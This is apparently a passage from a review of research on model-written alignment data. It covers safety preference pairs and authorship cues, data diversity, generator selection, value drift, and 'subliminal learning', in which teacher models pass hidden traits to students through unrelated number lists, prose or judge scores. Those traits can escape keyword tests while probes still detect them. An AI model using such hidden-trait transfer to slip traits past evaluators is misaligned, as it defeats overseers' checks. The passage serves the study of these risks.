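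The advantage of training on a model's own replies over a well-mixed pool depends on the safety measure. The model's own replies gave the safest result for all six models when GPT-4o rated the outputs, but the eleven-model pool was best or tied for best for all six when refusal phrases were the measure. GPT-4o's ratings are probably the better guide to harm, because the keyword measure counts a reply without a stock refusal as a successful attack, even if the model only changed the subject or wrote nonsense.

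### A classifier for chosen and rejected replies

To see what the models might be learning, Wang and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features of a text, to tell chosen from rejected replies. When GPT-4o had written the chosen replies and the trained model the rejected ones, the classifier's scores clustered near 1 and 0 with almost no overlap. When the trained model had written both, the scores overlapped heavily. One would expect this from attribution classifiers, which identify a text's author mainly by its wording.

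The DPO loss fits the same explanation. With GPT-4o's replies as the chosen ones, it fell almost to zero within the first few steps. Updates shrink along with the loss, so after that point the model could learn little more about safety from these pairs. With the model's own replies as the chosen ones, the loss fell slowly throughout training.

Separability alone doesn't prove that a model has learned who wrote the replies. A corpus in which every chosen reply refuses and every rejected reply complies would also be easy to separate, but by the difference the model is meant to learn. Wang and colleagues found the lowest attack success at moderate separability. When the classifier could barely separate the replies, the safety signal was probably too weak or inconsistent to learn from.

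They also tried to find the cue. For one of the six models, attack success was 51 percent with chosen replies from the original dataset. It was 49 percent after they matched the average length of chosen and rejected replies, 60 percent after they removed formatting artifacts, and 53 percent after they kept only pairs with equal relevance scores. With only 100 test prompts, these differences could be due to chance. The attribution results suggest that the cue may be a combination of habits that no single correction removes.

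A developer could separate authorship from content by training the classifier to predict who wrote replies to unrelated prompts, such as requests for recipes. If that classifier can pick out the chosen replies in the safety data, the preference labels contain information about authorship that is unrelated to safety.

### How much model-written text to add

Developers also mix model-written text with human text, and the share of each matters. In *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, Zhu and colleagues made seven versions of a model-written dataset with increasing variety. They lowered the variety of questions about long documents by replacing some with paraphrases of others. For five-sentence stories, they changed the number of seed topics. They fine-tuned models with 124 million to 8 billion parameters on these datasets and measured their loss on human-written test data.

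More varied data generally lowered the loss, but the models always did better with real data. This held even for the stories, where the model-written text had a higher distinct-5 score than the human text. The model-written stories differed from the human ones in length and content. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions (0 if they are identical) was between 2.5 and 3.0 for the stories, compared with about 0.01 for the questions. The most varied version of the stories also had the largest divergence, so raising the diversity score had moved them further from human writing.

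With the total size of the corpus fixed, replacing just 10 percent of the human examples with generated ones raised the loss. When human data was scarce, at about 2,200 question-answer pairs, adding generated pairs helped, although the model with a billion parameters got worse once about 80 percent of the data was generated. The less varied generated pairs helped more than the most varied ones. Adding generated stories made the model worse even though it raised the diversity score.

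These figures show that a diversity score can rise while the training result gets worse. They measure how well a model predicts human text, so they don't show which mixture leads to better judgment.

### Choosing a generator by its scores

A developer who doesn't have the resources to train on every candidate's text might use a corpus score to choose a generator. In *RoSE*, Cegin, Pecher and colleagues (2025) tested whether this works. Six models generated training data for three classification tasks (sentiment, topic and user intent) in 11 languages, for 33 cases in total. In each case, the researchers trained a small classifier on each generator's data and tested it on human-labelled examples. They then checked whether each score picked out the generator whose classifier did best.

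| Method | Best generator found, out of 33 cases |
|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | 3 |
| Token entropy | 4 |
| Distinct-2 | 5 |
| Random choice | 5 |
| Average cosine distance | 7 |
| Always the largest model | 12 |
| RoSE | 20 |

The word-based scores did no better than chance, and average cosine distance did barely better. RoSE trains a small classifier on each generator's data, tests it on the data from all the others, and picks the generator with the highest average score. On average, its choices scored 0.76 percentage points of F1 below the best generator, while always choosing the largest model scored 2.52 points below.

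RoSE depends on a few human examples in the generators' prompts. When Cegin and colleagues left out these examples, ten per label, three other methods beat it. The examples probably make the generated data resemble human data, so that testing on other models' output approximates testing on human data.

RoSE may also be a poor fit for values, because a verdict on the padded expense claim isn't right or wrong in the way a topic label is. If five generators recommend a warning and a sixth recommends forgiveness, a classifier trained on the sixth would do badly on the other five. RoSE would then reject the sixth, even though it is the only generator that adds a different verdict to the corpus.

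### Preference pairs with little difference in values

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) measured how models' values changed during training, which none of these tests did. It used 550 questions from the PRISM conversations on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. At regular points in training, each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or took no side. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers and agreed with 92 percent of GPT-4o's classifications. A model's value on a topic is the average of these probabilities, and its drift is the change in that average between two points in training.

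Supervised fine-tuning quickly changed the models' stances, even though both datasets were meant to teach them to follow instructions. After Llama 3 3B was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. After training on Alpaca, a model-written set of instructions, neutrality hardly changed and support rose by 0.15. These shifts match the stances in the datasets. Bhatia and colleagues classified 72.3 percent of the relevant WildChat replies as neutral and 67 percent of the Alpaca replies as supportive.

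The researchers then trained the fine-tuned models on UltraFeedback, the mixed-source corpus with 17 generators, and on HH-RLHF, another common preference dataset, using DPO, PPO and SimPO. They report that these datasets changed the models' values little or not at all. That is a fair description of the results for abortion, where no probability moved by more than 0.13, but it is less accurate for climate change, where SimPO training on UltraFeedback raised support by 0.27 and PPO raised it by 0.20.

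Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small drifts to a small value gap, the difference in stance between the chosen and rejected replies. In both datasets, the two replies in most pairs took nearly the same stance and differed in length, tone or style. Seventeen generators wrote replies in many ways, but the replies in a pair seldom took opposing positions.

To test the explanation, the researchers built pairs with a wide value gap. For each of 9,453 prompts, Qwen2.5-72B wrote one reply supporting a position and one opposing it. One version of the data used the supporting replies as the chosen ones, and the other used the opposing replies. When the supporting replies were chosen, DPO raised Llama 3B's support for immigration by 0.53, SimPO raised it by 0.15, and PPO left it unchanged. PPO penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point, and loosening that penalty allowed larger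 drifts. When the opposing replies were chosen, DPO moved the model only partway toward opposition because the model initially leaned toward support.

A single generator asked to take both sides moved values more than 17 generators did when each answered in its own way. This agrees with the PRISM training experiment, in which one model asked for diverse values outperformed a pool of 21 models.

Suppose a judge compares two replies from Corpus A and prefers "Give her a quiet verbal warning" to "A discreet reprimand would be enough". Both replies give the same verdict, so a model trained on this pair can learn a preference about wording but not about verdicts. In Corpus B, a judge might prefer "The manager should warn the employee" to "The manager should dismiss the employee", which differ only in the verb that carries the verdict. Corpus B's shared template lowered its scores for wording and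 embeddings, but it helps here because it leaves the model no stylistic cue to learn instead. Good preference pairs differ widely in values and little in style, and a diversity score for the whole corpus does not measure these differences within pairs.

### Traits in text about something else

The value gap concerns what replies openly recommend, but a generator can also pass on a trait through text that seems unrelated to it. Cloud, Le and colleagues named this subliminal learning in 2025, and *Nature* published their paper, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, in 2026.

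*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) describes the usual subliminal learning experiment. Researchers tell a teacher model in its instructions that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. They ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers and discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. They then fine-tune a student model on the remaining lists, without the cat instruction, and ask for its favorite animal. Students often say "cat" far more than before. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) uses a control student trained on lists that the same model generated without the instruction, which separates the effect of the teacher's trait from the effect of training on numbers.

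A reader would find no difference in content between the cat-loving teacher's number lists and the control's, and labeling them for ideas, verdicts or stances would give both the same scores. The difference may partly lie in how often each number occurs. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, replaced every number in a set of lists with a random draw that preserved only the teacher's number frequencies. The resulting lists produced 40 to 92 percent of the original effect in three versions of Pythia, a small research model, and 5 to 36 percent in four OLMo models. A developer with lists from both teachers could therefore sometimes detect a difference by counting the numbers, but could not tell from the counts that it concerned cats.

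Cloud and colleagues found that the effect largely required the teacher and student to share a base model, the pretrained model from which developers make a chat model. Their mathematical explanation is that if two models start from the same weights, a training step that makes the student imitate the teacher's output, on any subject, also tends to move the student's weights toward the teacher's.

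Later work mostly supports this condition, but some transfer can occur without it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. Qwen students of a cat-loving OLMo teacher named cats 1.2 percent of the time, compared with 2.0 percent before training. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen student and a Llama student trained on the same million number lists from a cat-loving Qwen teacher. The Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80 percent of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student named cats in a few percent, up from none in 1,000.

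Tang and colleagues varied what the teacher and student had in common. They compared each student with controls that had learned from a teacher without the trait, and counted how often the student's preference exceeded that of every control.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
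| Different starting weights and different order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Even the last row has more than three times as many such runs as expected by chance, so the effect doesn't require a shared base model. But sharing one makes the effect much larger and more reliable.

The effect can also be fragile. Nief and colleagues found it with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to a model's weights, but not when they trained all the weights. It also mostly vanished when the student's system prompt at test time differed from the one in training. Tang and colleagues did find transfer after training all the weights of a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, so the effect isn't limited to LoRA.

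Alignment corpora contain prose rather than number lists, and prose may carry traits more easily. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that a teacher's preference passed to students through faithful paraphrases of unrelated text, and even through text that contradicted the preference. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites one study in which a trait passed between model families through natural language, and another in which natural language influenced a different model more readily than numbers did. However, ordinary prose can contain more faint associations with the trait that a filter misses, and those would not depend on a shared base model.

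The generators of a mixed-source corpus may therefore not have equal influence per text. A generator that shares a base model with the model in training could pass on habits that the others mostly can't. This may happen when a developer's earlier model writes much of the data for its successor, as Claude does at Anthropic, if both come from the same base. These experiments used one teacher per student, so they don't show how much text by other generators would dilute the trait.

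Judge models may also pass traits to the models they score. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had a student model write invented words or numbers while a judge model that preferred one animal scored the output. The student's preference moved slightly towards the judge's animal in 17 of the 46 valid combinations of model, judge and animals. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family.

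Testing the trained model's behavior can also miss an inherited trait. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained ten generations of students, each on the previous generation's filtered output, and the trait persisted throughout. When they removed the default system prompt, a keyword search did not find the trait in the tenth generation's answers, but a probe of the models' internal activations still detected it on every prompt.
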